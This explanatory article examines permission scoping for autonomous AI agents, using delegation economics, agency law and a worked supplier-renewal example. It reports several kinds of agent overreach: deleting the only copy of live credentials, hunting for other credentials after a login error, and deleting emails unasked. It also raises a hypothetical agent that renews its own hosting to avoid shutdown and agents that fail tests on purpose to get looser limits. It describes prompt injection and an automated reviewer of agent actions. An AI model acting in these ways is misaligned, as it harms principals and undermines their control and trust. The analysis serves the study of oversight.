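# Permission Scoping for Autonomous AI Agents: Permitted Actions That Harm the Principal

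## How can an action be permitted and still be wrong?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Besides drafting an email or summarising an invoice, as a chatbot does, an agent can send the email and pay the invoice. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics. Permission scoping means setting limits on what an agent may do for its principal.

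An agent can harm its principal by getting around its limits, but it can also do so while obeying all of them. For example, it can use only its own accounts, follow the wording of its instructions and still spend its principal's money on something nobody needs. Much of the confusion about such cases arises because people can mean four different things when they say an agent was "allowed" to do something.

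### How a model's output becomes an action

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US federal standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" is important because an agent given a request such as "deal with this month's renewals" works out the steps itself, whereas a payroll program pays the people on its list.

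A tool is a program that does one kind of job for the model, such as searching the web, deleting a file or making a payment. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, says the model "never runs anything on its own". A developer first lists the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the supplier and amount for a payment. Other software runs the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model makes another request or stops.

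The harness is the software that runs the tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's coding agent, uses the term for the layer around the model that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, databases and websites in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent).

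These tool calls pass through the harness, so it is a natural place for permission rules. The harness can run a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions, however, has effect only if the model follows it. Yan (2026) also notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

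### Access, express permission, actual authority and interests

Access is what the technical system lets the agent do, whether or not anyone wants it done. It is often very wide. For example, Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the agent can run any command they could run themselves, subject to the approvals they choose to require. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the gap between access and permission. The test deliberately leaves forbidden actions technically possible, on the reasoning that the ability to delete files is not permission to delete them.

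Express permission is what the words of an instruction, policy or contract allow. In agent products, it is often given as standing rules. In Yan's study, one of three groups of participants set such rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule covers a whole kind of action, and any kind broad enough to be worth a rule will include both sensible and foolish actions.

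In the law of human agents, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), actual authority is what the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants at the moment it acts. This can go beyond the principal's instructions. An agent told to renew a contract may also download the invoice and fill in the payment reference. Actual authority can also be narrower than the instructions, because a permission given in January may not reflect what the principal wants in June, and the agent may have seen evidence of the change. The outcome doesn't affect whether the agent had authority, since the test is what it could reasonably believe when it acted.

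The limits of an agent's actual authority are often unclear. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the principal asks the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI agent also sends the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The judges disagreed only about how much "dates" covers: the human judge thought the agent went too far, while the AI judge considered the additions ordinary context.

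A principal's interests are what actually serves the principal, whether or not the principal has said so. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might aim to satisfy, including a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences revealed by the person's behaviour, and what is objectively good for the person. King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, is the standard example of the danger in following instructions literally. Intentions are a better target but still imperfect, since people form them on bad information or want things that hurt them. Express permission belongs with instructions on this list, and actual authority is close to intentions, as far as the agent can make them out.

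### One purchasing agent, three renewals

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its supplier contracts up to date. The agent's account in the purchasing system can renew any contract at any price. A written rule lets it renew contracts that cost less than $10,000 a year without asking anyone.

In version A, a software licence costing $9,600 a year comes up for renewal after the team that used it has closed. The agent has read a memo announcing the closure but renews the licence anyway.

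In version B everything is the same except that no memo reached the agent, and nothing else in its records hinted at the closure.

In version C, the contract costs $10,400, the company clearly needs it, and a discount expires that night. The agent renews the contract without asking, and the company saves money.

| Version | Access | Express permission | Actual authority | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
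| A: $9,600 licence, team closed, memo read | Yes | Yes, the price is under the limit | No, the agent had reason to know that nobody wanted the licence | Harmed |
| B: same licence, no memo | Yes | Yes, the price is under the limit | Yes, the agent had no reason for doubt | Harmed |
| C: useful $10,400 contract, discount about to expire | Yes | No, the price is over the limit | No, the company had kept this decision for a person | Served |

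The account could make all three renewals, so a check on access alone would allow them all. If the harness enforced the $10,000 limit, it would block version C, the only renewal that helped the company, and allow the two wasteful ones.

In Version A, the rule still allowed the agent to renew the licence, since nobody had amended it and $9,600 is less than $10,000. But the company could no longer want the renewal. The rule was meant to spare people from approving routine renewals of things in use, and the memo showed that this licence no longer fit that description. One of the pressures Zhang and colleagues put on agents closely resembles this case. An old directive still seems to apply, although a fact within the agent's reach shows that its context has changed.

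The phrase "had read" is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a clerk. When a session grows long, Claude Code's harness summarises the earlier part, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early on. If the summary left out the memo, the model no longer had it when it renewed the licence, though the company would reasonably assume its agent had been informed. The table assumes the memo was still in the model's input.

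In Version B, good conduct still leads to a bad result. The agent followed the rule and had every reason to think the company wanted the licence, but the company lost $9,600. If the agent could have learned of the closure from a quick look at the staff directory, one could argue that a reasonable agent would have looked, and the "yes" under actual authority would be less certain.

Even if the company would have wanted the discount, that doesn't justify version C, because the rule left decisions on contracts above $10,000 to a person. If the agent had asked and received approval before midnight, the same renewal would have been fine on all four counts.

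The three versions leave out some of the ways the four notions can differ. If the written rule also covered cancellations but the account had no cancel function, the agent would have express permission without access, which would cause a delay but probably no damage. In most renewals all four agree, so the differences are easy to overlook.

### Overreach and permitted-but-harmful action

The table shows two kinds of failure. Overreach is an action that the agent's access allows but its actual authority does not, as in versions A and C. A permitted-but-harmful action is one that access and express permission both allow but that damages the principal's interests, as in versions A and B. The categories overlap in version A, but neither contains the other.

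Researchers have mostly measured overreach, under names such as "overeager", "out-of-scope" or "out-of-authorization" behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents on harmless requests, gives a formal definition. With $\text{Auth}$ for the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, an action $op$ is overeager when

$$op \notin \text{Auth} \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right).$$

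Here $\Sigma$ is the state of the agent's surroundings: files, running programs, network connections and the history of the code. The action must fall outside what the request authorises, and it must either change something or read from a location on the researchers' predefined list of sensitive locations, $R_{\text{sensitive}}$. An agent that considers a deletion but does not carry it out is not overeager under this definition.

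In the study's leading example, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Some are rubbish, but one holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five because it misjudged how much the request covered.

The formula does not include harm, so version C counts as overeager and version B does not, although B harms the company exactly as much as A. A test based only on damage would instead miss overeager actions that do no harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, a user who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that she has lost only promotions.

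Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because it weakens Emily's control over her agent and her reasons to trust it. That should probably matter even to a company pleased with its discount in version C. The limit was there to save somebody from checking every large renewal, and once the agent treats it as optional, somebody has to start checking again.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

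Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic reviewer for the coding agent's actions, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

One cause is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes a step beyond what the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. The renewal in version C has the same cause.

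The agent can also make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach. It might wipe a database that it takes for a private test copy, when several colleagues depend on it.

The third cause is prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. For example, an attacker might write in a document that any agent reading it should send the user's stored passwords to an outside address "for validation".

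The last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no example and wrote that it did not "currently see this in practice", though it evaluates each model for misalignment before release. It wrote this around the time of Sonnet 4.6 and has since released newer models. A hypothetical example is a purchasing agent that keeps renewing the hosting contract it runs on to avoid being shut down.

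Other lists divide these failures differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts misalignment, misunderstanding and deception by a third party under one heading, misaligned goals. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Errors in carrying out a task that the model has understood go under a separate heading. NIST separates attacks and planted backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model does damage by itself, but its examples of that risk are models that game their objectives or pursue the wrong ones, not models that try too hard to help.

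Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to catch because they involve no attacker or hostile aim. A filter for planted instructions won't detect them, and neither will a search of the model's reasoning for bad intentions. Anthropic observes that overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorised. It tuned its reviewer to overeagerness and honest mistakes because they were the causes it had specific examples of from internal testing.

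Version B fits the list least well. The agent acted on a false belief about who was using the licence, so one could call the renewal an honest mistake, but a careful human clerk with the same information would also have renewed it. The company could have saved its $9,600 only by getting the memo to the person or agent handling the renewals.

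## Why can no list of permissions cover everything the principal wants?

After the wasted licence renewal, the company could add a line to its rule forbidding renewals for teams that have closed. That line would have saved the $9,600, but it would not cover a team that closes next month, a team that has moved to a rival product, or a team that could get the same software free from the parent company. The company can keep adding lines for years, but most will address mistakes that have already happened.

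Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party acts for another, the two want somewhat different things, and the agent usually knows more about the case at hand. Most of the theory concerns managers, employees and contractors, but much of it also applies to a software agent with a company account. One of its models is simple enough that we can calculate how much harm remains under the best possible limit.

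### The cost of having someone act for you

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling called what a principal loses by delegating "agency costs". *Back to Jensen and Meckling*, a university lecture note, gives their definition of agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. The principal pays monitoring costs to watch and restrict the agent. The agent pays bonding costs to reassure the principal, for instance by hiring an auditor to check its books. Residual loss is the damage that remains because the agent still makes some decisions that aren't best for the principal.

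Permission rules are a form of monitoring. Somebody has to write them, test them and deal with the useful requests they block. This work costs money, so a sensible company stops adding rules once the next one would cost more than it saves. Even a careful company's rules will therefore permit some harmful renewals.

That argument is only about price, though. It leaves open whether a company with unlimited time and money could write the full list.

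### Why contracts have gaps

The full list would resemble what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons people rarely write one. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for those they do foresee may not be worth the effort. Some important facts can't be verified by a court or described unambiguously. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge fill it. One party may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal valuable information.

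Even a contract that looks complete can have such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, due next Tuesday, for $200. Presumably neither party expects the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the order doesn't include these exceptions.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss the reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's behaviour during training. They argue that designers get it wrong for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

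The argument applies at least as strongly to a permission list, since most lists name kinds of action and hardly mention circumstances. A list that forbids whatever it doesn't mention covers every case, but it gets many of them wrong. It blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include, and the actions it permits can still be foolish in some circumstances.

### Who decides in the gaps

If a contract can't cover everything, someone needs the right to decide the cases it omits. In the 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership in which owning an asset means holding that right over its use. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary of the result, the right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit. If that party is the agent, it may be best to sell it the firm, because an owner bears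 the consequences of its own decisions.

An AI agent can't buy the firm, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest instead giving it an objective that includes the wider returns to its work. A social network could reward its photo-tagging program for good tags, and also for network growth, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. But a company that deploys somebody else's model can rarely change what the model learned to pursue, so it is easier for the company to keep the right to decide for itself.

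Keeping the right to decide may not give the principal much control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can overrule any proposal. But if she knows much less than her subordinate and their aims are not too far apart, she does best to accept his proposal, because she might pick something worse.

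In their model, the two of them look into a set of possible projects. The manager learns what each project is worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. If the manager is informed, she picks her favourite project, which brings her $B$. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which brings her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their aims agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. With $g_P(E)$ as the cost of her own investigation, her expected payoff is

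$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

Suppose a manager learns the facts in 10% of cases and her subordinate independently learns them in 90%. His preferred project goes through when he knows the facts and she doesn't, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, even though she could have refused every time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes. A manager with too many matters under her formal authority ends up approving many projects that aren't the best for her. An AI agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon can quickly overload its principal in the same way.

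A human subordinate puts more effort into research when his manager investigates less, because the research pays off for him mainly when she doesn't overrule him. It isn't clear that this applies to AI agents, since a language model may search just as thoroughly when it expects a reviewer to reject its plan. If so, the case for leaving the model real authority is weaker than it would be for an employee, and rests mostly on saving the principal's time.

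### Effort goes where the measurement is

A principal who can measure only part of the job faces another difficulty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

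The model mostly supports the opponents. An agent divides its attention between tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total amount of attention. If an extra hour earns more on one task than on another, the agent moves every hour to the task that earns more. So when the principal can't measure, and therefore can't reward, one of two important tasks, any reward for the other draws attention away from the unmeasured one. A fixed wage can then be best, even if the other task can be measured well.

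A principal can direct an agent's attention by rewarding a task or by restricting the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have some freedom to do personal business during working hours, because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling. A bureaucrat on a fixed salary needs stricter rules. By the same reasoning, a company should give an AI agent the most freedom on work whose success it can test fully and quickly. Contract renewal is a poor candidate for such freedom, since anyone can count the contracts renewed on time, but few companies count how many of those contracts were needed.

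Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that what looks like one task is often several. An instruction to get coffee, for example, also means not hurting anyone in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. The designer may have to weaken the reward for speed to get any courtesy at all.

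### How people fill the gaps

People manage to delegate despite these many gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety to explain why. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. When it is put into use, a vase is in its path. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over.

A human mover whose contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases will still walk around a vase in her path. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the written contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, and she may lose her job, damage her reputation in the trade or simply feel ashamed. Her employer can safely leave vases out of the contract because both of them know roughly how an outsider would judge the case. The legal test for actual authority relies on the same shared knowledge.

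Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think that designers can solve the problem by writing the norms into the machine, because that would require another contract that is impossible to write. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care if the vase broke. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an aligned AI will need the human ability to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and will need to count that condemnation against an action.

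They wrote this in 2018, when the systems they had in mind learned from numerical rewards. Language models have since learned from a huge amount of human writing about employers, accidents and blame, and nearly any current model will advise a mover to go around the vase. Models therefore seem largely able to predict what people would condemn. It is much less certain that an agent will give that prediction enough weight in the middle of a task. The coding agent that deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials would probably have advised against it if someone had asked.

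A human mover also has wages and a reputation to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that such outside penalties are hard to apply to AI, and they look to an internal substitute that would work as guilt or shame does in people.

### The best possible spending limit

A principal who can't count on shared norms has to rely on the permissions themselves. In *On The Theory of Delegation*, Holmstrom studied how good permissions can be, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) extended the analysis in *Optimal delegation*. In this setting, the agent knows more than the principal but has a bias, and the principal can't make the agent's pay depend on its decisions. The principal can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one it likes best.

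In the simplest version, the right action is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For example, $\theta$ could be the right amount to spend, as a share of the most that could ever be right. The agent sees $\theta$ and the principal doesn't. If the agent takes action $a$, the principal loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent prefers $a = \theta + b$, where the bias $b$ is positive, so it always wants to do somewhat more than it should.

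With full discretion, the agent overshoots by $b$ every time and the principal loses $b^2$. With no discretion, the principal fixes the action at 1/2 and loses 1/12, or about 0.0833, on average.

Now suppose the principal sets a cap $c$, with $c$ at least as large as $b$. When $\theta$ is below $c-b$, the agent's preferred action is under the cap, so the agent takes it and the loss is $b^2$. When $\theta$ is higher, the agent goes up to the cap and stops, and the loss is $(c-\theta)^2$. Averaging over all values of $\theta$ gives

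$$L(c) = \int_0^{c-b} b^2\,d\theta + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{(1-c)^3+b^3}{3}.$$

The derivative is

$$L'(c) = b^2 - (1-c)^2.$$

For $b$ below 1/2, this is zero at $c = 1-b$. The principal would gain by loosening a tighter cap or tightening a looser one, so the best cap is $1-b$. Substituting that cap into the formula gives a loss of $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$.

| Bias $b$ | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best cap | Share of that loss where the cap does not bind |
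|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0% |

In the row for a bias of 0.2, the cap of 0.8 stops the agent only when the right action is above 0.6. In the other 60% of cases, the agent does 0.2 too much and the cap never stops it. Those cases contribute 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 of the total loss of 0.0293, or about 82%.

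The other 0.0053 splits evenly between two cases. When the right action is between 0.6 and 0.8, the agent stops at the cap but has still done too much. When it is above 0.8, the cap prevents the agent from doing enough. Altogether, about 91% of the loss comes from the agent doing too much with the principal's permission.

Tightening the cap to 0.7 would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more actions the principal needs, and the loss would rise to about 0.0317. Any cap that lets the agent respond to circumstances will therefore also allow some harm.

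A cap also removes a smaller share of the loss when the agent is less biased. The best cap removes a fraction $\tfrac{4}{3}b$ of the loss under full discretion, which is 27% at a bias of 0.2 but only 13% at 0.1. As the bias falls, the remaining harm shrinks, but more of it comes from cases where the cap doesn't bind. Once the bias reaches 1/2, the best cap is 1/2 and it always binds. The agent then does the same thing whatever it knows, so the principal might as well give it no discretion.

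A more complicated set of permissions, such as one that allows some low values and some high ones but forbids those in between, wouldn't help here. Holmstrom proved that an unbroken range is best in this simple case, and Alonso and Matouschek showed that this holds more generally when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Even the best set falls short because it stays the same whatever $\theta$ turns out to be. A principal who could write a separate rule for each value of $\theta$ would lose nothing, but that would require the complete contract again.

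### How well the model fits AI agents

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this model to AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, where the cap stands for "a spending, tool-use, or authorization limit". They call their examples deliberately stylised, and the biases in them are not measured from real agents. The percentages above therefore show how the harm divides in the model and don't estimate how much a company will lose.

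They also compare the cap with a cruder arrangement where an overseer can only approve an agent for unrestricted use or reject it and use the fixed action. For an overseer who shares the principal's aims, approval makes sense only up to a bias of about 0.29. At a bias of 0.3, the overseer would reject the agent and accept a loss of 0.0833, while the best cap would reduce the loss to 0.054. So a limit can be well worth having even though most of the harm remains.

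#### A known bias

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Bergemann and colleagues drop the assumption. If the bias has mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best cap is

$$c = 1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2},$$

provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap itself. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.776 and the loss rises from 0.0293 to about 0.0332.

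The principal gains nothing by asking the agent how biased it is and setting the cap accordingly. Agents would answer honestly only if the more biased ones got caps at least as loose as the others, which is the reverse of what the principal wants, so a single cap for all agents does at least as well. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar conclusion for any principal whose losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

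However, uncertainty about an agent's preferences can justify giving it more discretion. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows this by judging a set of permissions by its worst case rather than its average. The added permissions can include actions that would never be best for the principal in any circumstances. How much discretion to give an agent whose preferences are uncertain therefore depends partly on whether the principal cares about the average result or the worst one.

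A company could also test the agent first and set its cap based on the score. Bergemann and colleagues show that this works well if more capable agents are less biased. If they are more biased, the company would want tighter caps for stronger agents, but a strong agent could fail the test on purpose to get a looser cap. The company may as well skip the test and use the same cap for every agent.

#### A constant bias

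A constant push towards doing too much describes overeagerness fairly well, but fits the other causes of dangerous actions less closely. The agent in the model always knows the right action, so it can't wipe a database because it is mistaken about who owns it. Planted instructions also wouldn't push an agent in the same direction each time.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to arrange an AI's information and discretion to bound the damage when the user doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or hurt them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* weighs an agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. An agent must be almost perfectly aligned to be trusted with whatever problem comes up, but a less aligned agent may still be worth using for a particular job if it knows more or can do more than the principal. A misaligned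 agent can also be worth using in the cap model, where a capped agent does slightly better than a fixed action even at a bias of 0.4.

#### A single action

The model's agent acts once, while a real one may act hundreds of times in a session. A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. Twenty useless renewals at $9,600 each cost $192,000, and none breaks a $10,000 limit per action. Bergemann and colleagues point out that one can treat a whole sequence of actions as a single choice, but they expect the best set of permissions would then be much harder to work out. The principal may also want to change the rules partway through, after seeing what the agent has done.

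#### A principal who keeps to the limit

The model assumes that the principal sets the cap and then leaves the agent's choices alone, which is hard to do. If the agent picks 0.5 and the principal knows that the agent's bias is 0.2, the principal can work out that 0.3 was right and will want to cut the action back. An agent that expects the cut will pick a higher number, and its choices will no longer reveal what it knows.

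Software makes part of this commitment easy because a harness can apply the same limit every time, but the people in charge of it can still raise the limit whenever it gets in their way. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied principals who can only partly commit and found that a simple threshold is still best when the bias is small.

Users may also get around a limit by misdescribing what they want. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers an agent that acts on what its principal tells it, under a guardrail that restricts its actions. The paper proves that no guardrail can have all of these properties at once:

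- it blocks the action that would be best for a principal who describes their wishes honestly;
- it leaves that action available under some other description;
- it gives the principal no reason to lie.

If an agent refuses a legitimate purchase but would make it under a different label, the user has a reason to mislabel the purchase. The designer can remove that reason by allowing the purchase or by blocking it under every label, but blocking it would deprive the user of something useful.

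The same paper proposes measuring within-range regret, which is how much better the principal could have done with another action available to the agent. It is positive only if the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's interests. In the spending model, an agent that spends 0.5 when 0.3 was both right and permitted has a regret of 0.04. A tighter cap reduces this regret only by removing options.

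Changing what the agent pursues can do better. Bergemann and colleagues consider an overseer who knows the bias and can adjust the agent's rewards. If the overseer charges the agent $2b$ for each unit of action, the agent chooses $a$ to maximise

$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba,$$

and the best choice is exactly $a = \theta$. The charge cancels the bias at every value of $\theta$, including the low values that no sensible cap would reach, and the principal loses nothing. To use this remedy, someone must know the bias and be able to change what the agent is rewarded for. The provider that trains the model may be able to do so, but the company that deploys it usually controls little more than the permissions.

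## What does the law say of an agent who keeps to the letter?

Companies have long employed people with interests of their own, so courts have often had to judge an agent who followed an instruction word for word and still harmed the principal. US law makes the agent responsible for interpreting instructions sensibly, rather than asking the principal to write longer ones. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty, even in situations the instructions don't cover. Judges developed these rules for human agents, and whether software can owe the same duties is a separate question.

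### Who counts as an agent

Agency law in the United States is mostly common law, which judges develop case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises it in the Restatement of Agency. Courts often rely on the Restatement, although it isn't legislation.

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency relationship arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's lead drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that control, representation and loyalty are all essential to agency.

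One of her examples is a 2013 case about a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage. The state's elected officials had declined to defend the measure in court, and the campaigners who had proposed it wanted to do so as agents of the state. The US Supreme Court held that they weren't agents, because nobody could tell them which arguments to make and they owed the people of California no loyalty.

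Economists use the word "agent" more loosely than the common law does. DeMott (2007) points out in *Disloyal Agents* that garage mechanics and architects count as agents in economics because their customers leave some decisions to them. They don't fit the common-law definition, which requires a power to change the principal's legal position. Someone who renews a company's supplier contracts would fit it, because each renewal commits the company to pay.

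### What an instruction authorises

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, this covers what the principal's words state or imply and any steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. For example, a driver sent across the country with a package can buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

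In a harder example, Pat, a photographer, lets a business manager called Anne endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. Anne understands from what Pat has told her that she may not make other agreements on Pat's behalf. One cheque has a line printed on the back under which anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Anne knows that Pat has not let her give up legal claims, so by the test in section 2.02 she has no actual authority for the release, even though the same signature deposits the cheque. A purchasing agent that clicks "renew" on a page containing new contract terms is in much the same position.

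Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to the principal. If a manager says "renew everything" and her assistant knows she means everything except trial subscriptions, the assistant can't justify renewing the trials by citing the word "everything". An agent who is unsure what an instruction means can't simply choose the reading that suits the agent best.

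Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, it ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. The memo about the closed team had this effect in version A of the renewal example. Similarly, under the Restatement, a principal's death or change of mind can end the agent's authority, but only once the agent has notice of it.

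Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. More specific rules forbid the agent to take benefits from third parties, act for the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

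An agent can breach the duty of loyalty while staying within its authority. Suppose a human purchasing manager may choose any supplier that charges a fair price. She chooses one that does, and the supplier pays for her holiday in return. She had the authority to choose that supplier and the company got a fair contract, but she breached her duty by accepting the holiday.

### "Buy no more horses"

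An agent has a duty to interpret instructions faithfully. DeMott takes this to mean reading them as the principal would wish at the moment the agent decides what to do. For example, the owner of a riding school might tell her purchasing agent, "Buy no more horses", because her stables are full.

The next day the owner sells half her horses and boards a long flight. The buyer learns that she has lessons booked for the weekend and can't give them without replacements. The reason for her order no longer applies, so he might reasonably believe that she would now want him to buy. That belief would be harder to defend if he could reach her by phone, because he could ask her.

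Now suppose the stables are still full, but the buyer finds a fine horse at half price and buys it anyway, knowing that the order still reflects what the owner wants. He has breached his duty to follow instructions, even if she later sells the horse at a profit. Version C of the renewal example, where the agent exceeded its limit to get a discount, is the same kind of case.

The buyer could also follow the order's wording and still be disloyal. Suppose he buys six mules from his brother, which the order allows as worded because mules aren't horses. But he knows the owner gave the order because she had no room, and mules need stalls too. Since he knows what she meant, he has no authority to buy them, and he is also putting his brother's interests ahead of hers.

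Instructions can also leave out an opportunity nobody foresaw. Suppose an army patrol has orders to survey a road and return, and on the way it meets an unguarded enemy general. The orders don't mention capturing anyone, and the general will be gone before the soldiers can ask. They have to work out what their commander would want if he could see what they see. He would probably want the general captured. But if the soldiers know their army is planning a surprise attack, they might reasonably decide that a missing general would alert the enemy.

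Similar reasoning can lead to overreach. The coding agent that hit a login error and searched for other credentials could have defended this as what the user would have wanted. But a user, unlike the patrol's commander, can often answer a question within minutes, and waiting usually does little harm, so the case for acting on a guess is much weaker for most AI agents than for the patrol.

### Why the principal's present wishes count

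DeMott explains that an agent should follow the principal's present wishes because an agent is an extension of the principal, not a substitute. Some fiduciaries, such as trustees, act as substitutes and have to judge for themselves what is best for the people they serve. A principal stays in control of an agent, can give new instructions at any time, and directly bears the legal consequences of what the agent does. An earlier instruction is therefore evidence of what the principal wants now, and the agent has to consider it along with any later evidence.

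An agent's authority ends when the principal dies, because there is no longer anyone to represent, but a trust can continue for decades after its creator dies.

This view also limits what an agent can do in the name of loyalty. An agent who thinks a renewal is foolish can tell the principal so. But if the principal knows the facts and still wants the renewal, the agent has to make it, provided it is lawful.

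### How an agent differs from a supplier

A supplier bound only by a contract owes the company much less than an agent does. The vendor of the $9,600 licence has to provide working software at the agreed price. If the vendor hears that the team using it has closed, it can generally keep quiet and hope for a renewal. A human purchasing agent who knows of the closure can't keep quiet, because the agent is supposed to act for the company.

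DeMott treats loyalty as separate from the duties in the agent's contract, so an agent can complete every task in the contract and still be disloyal. She describes disloyalty as a betrayal of the principal's interests and an ordinary breach of contract as only a disappointment.

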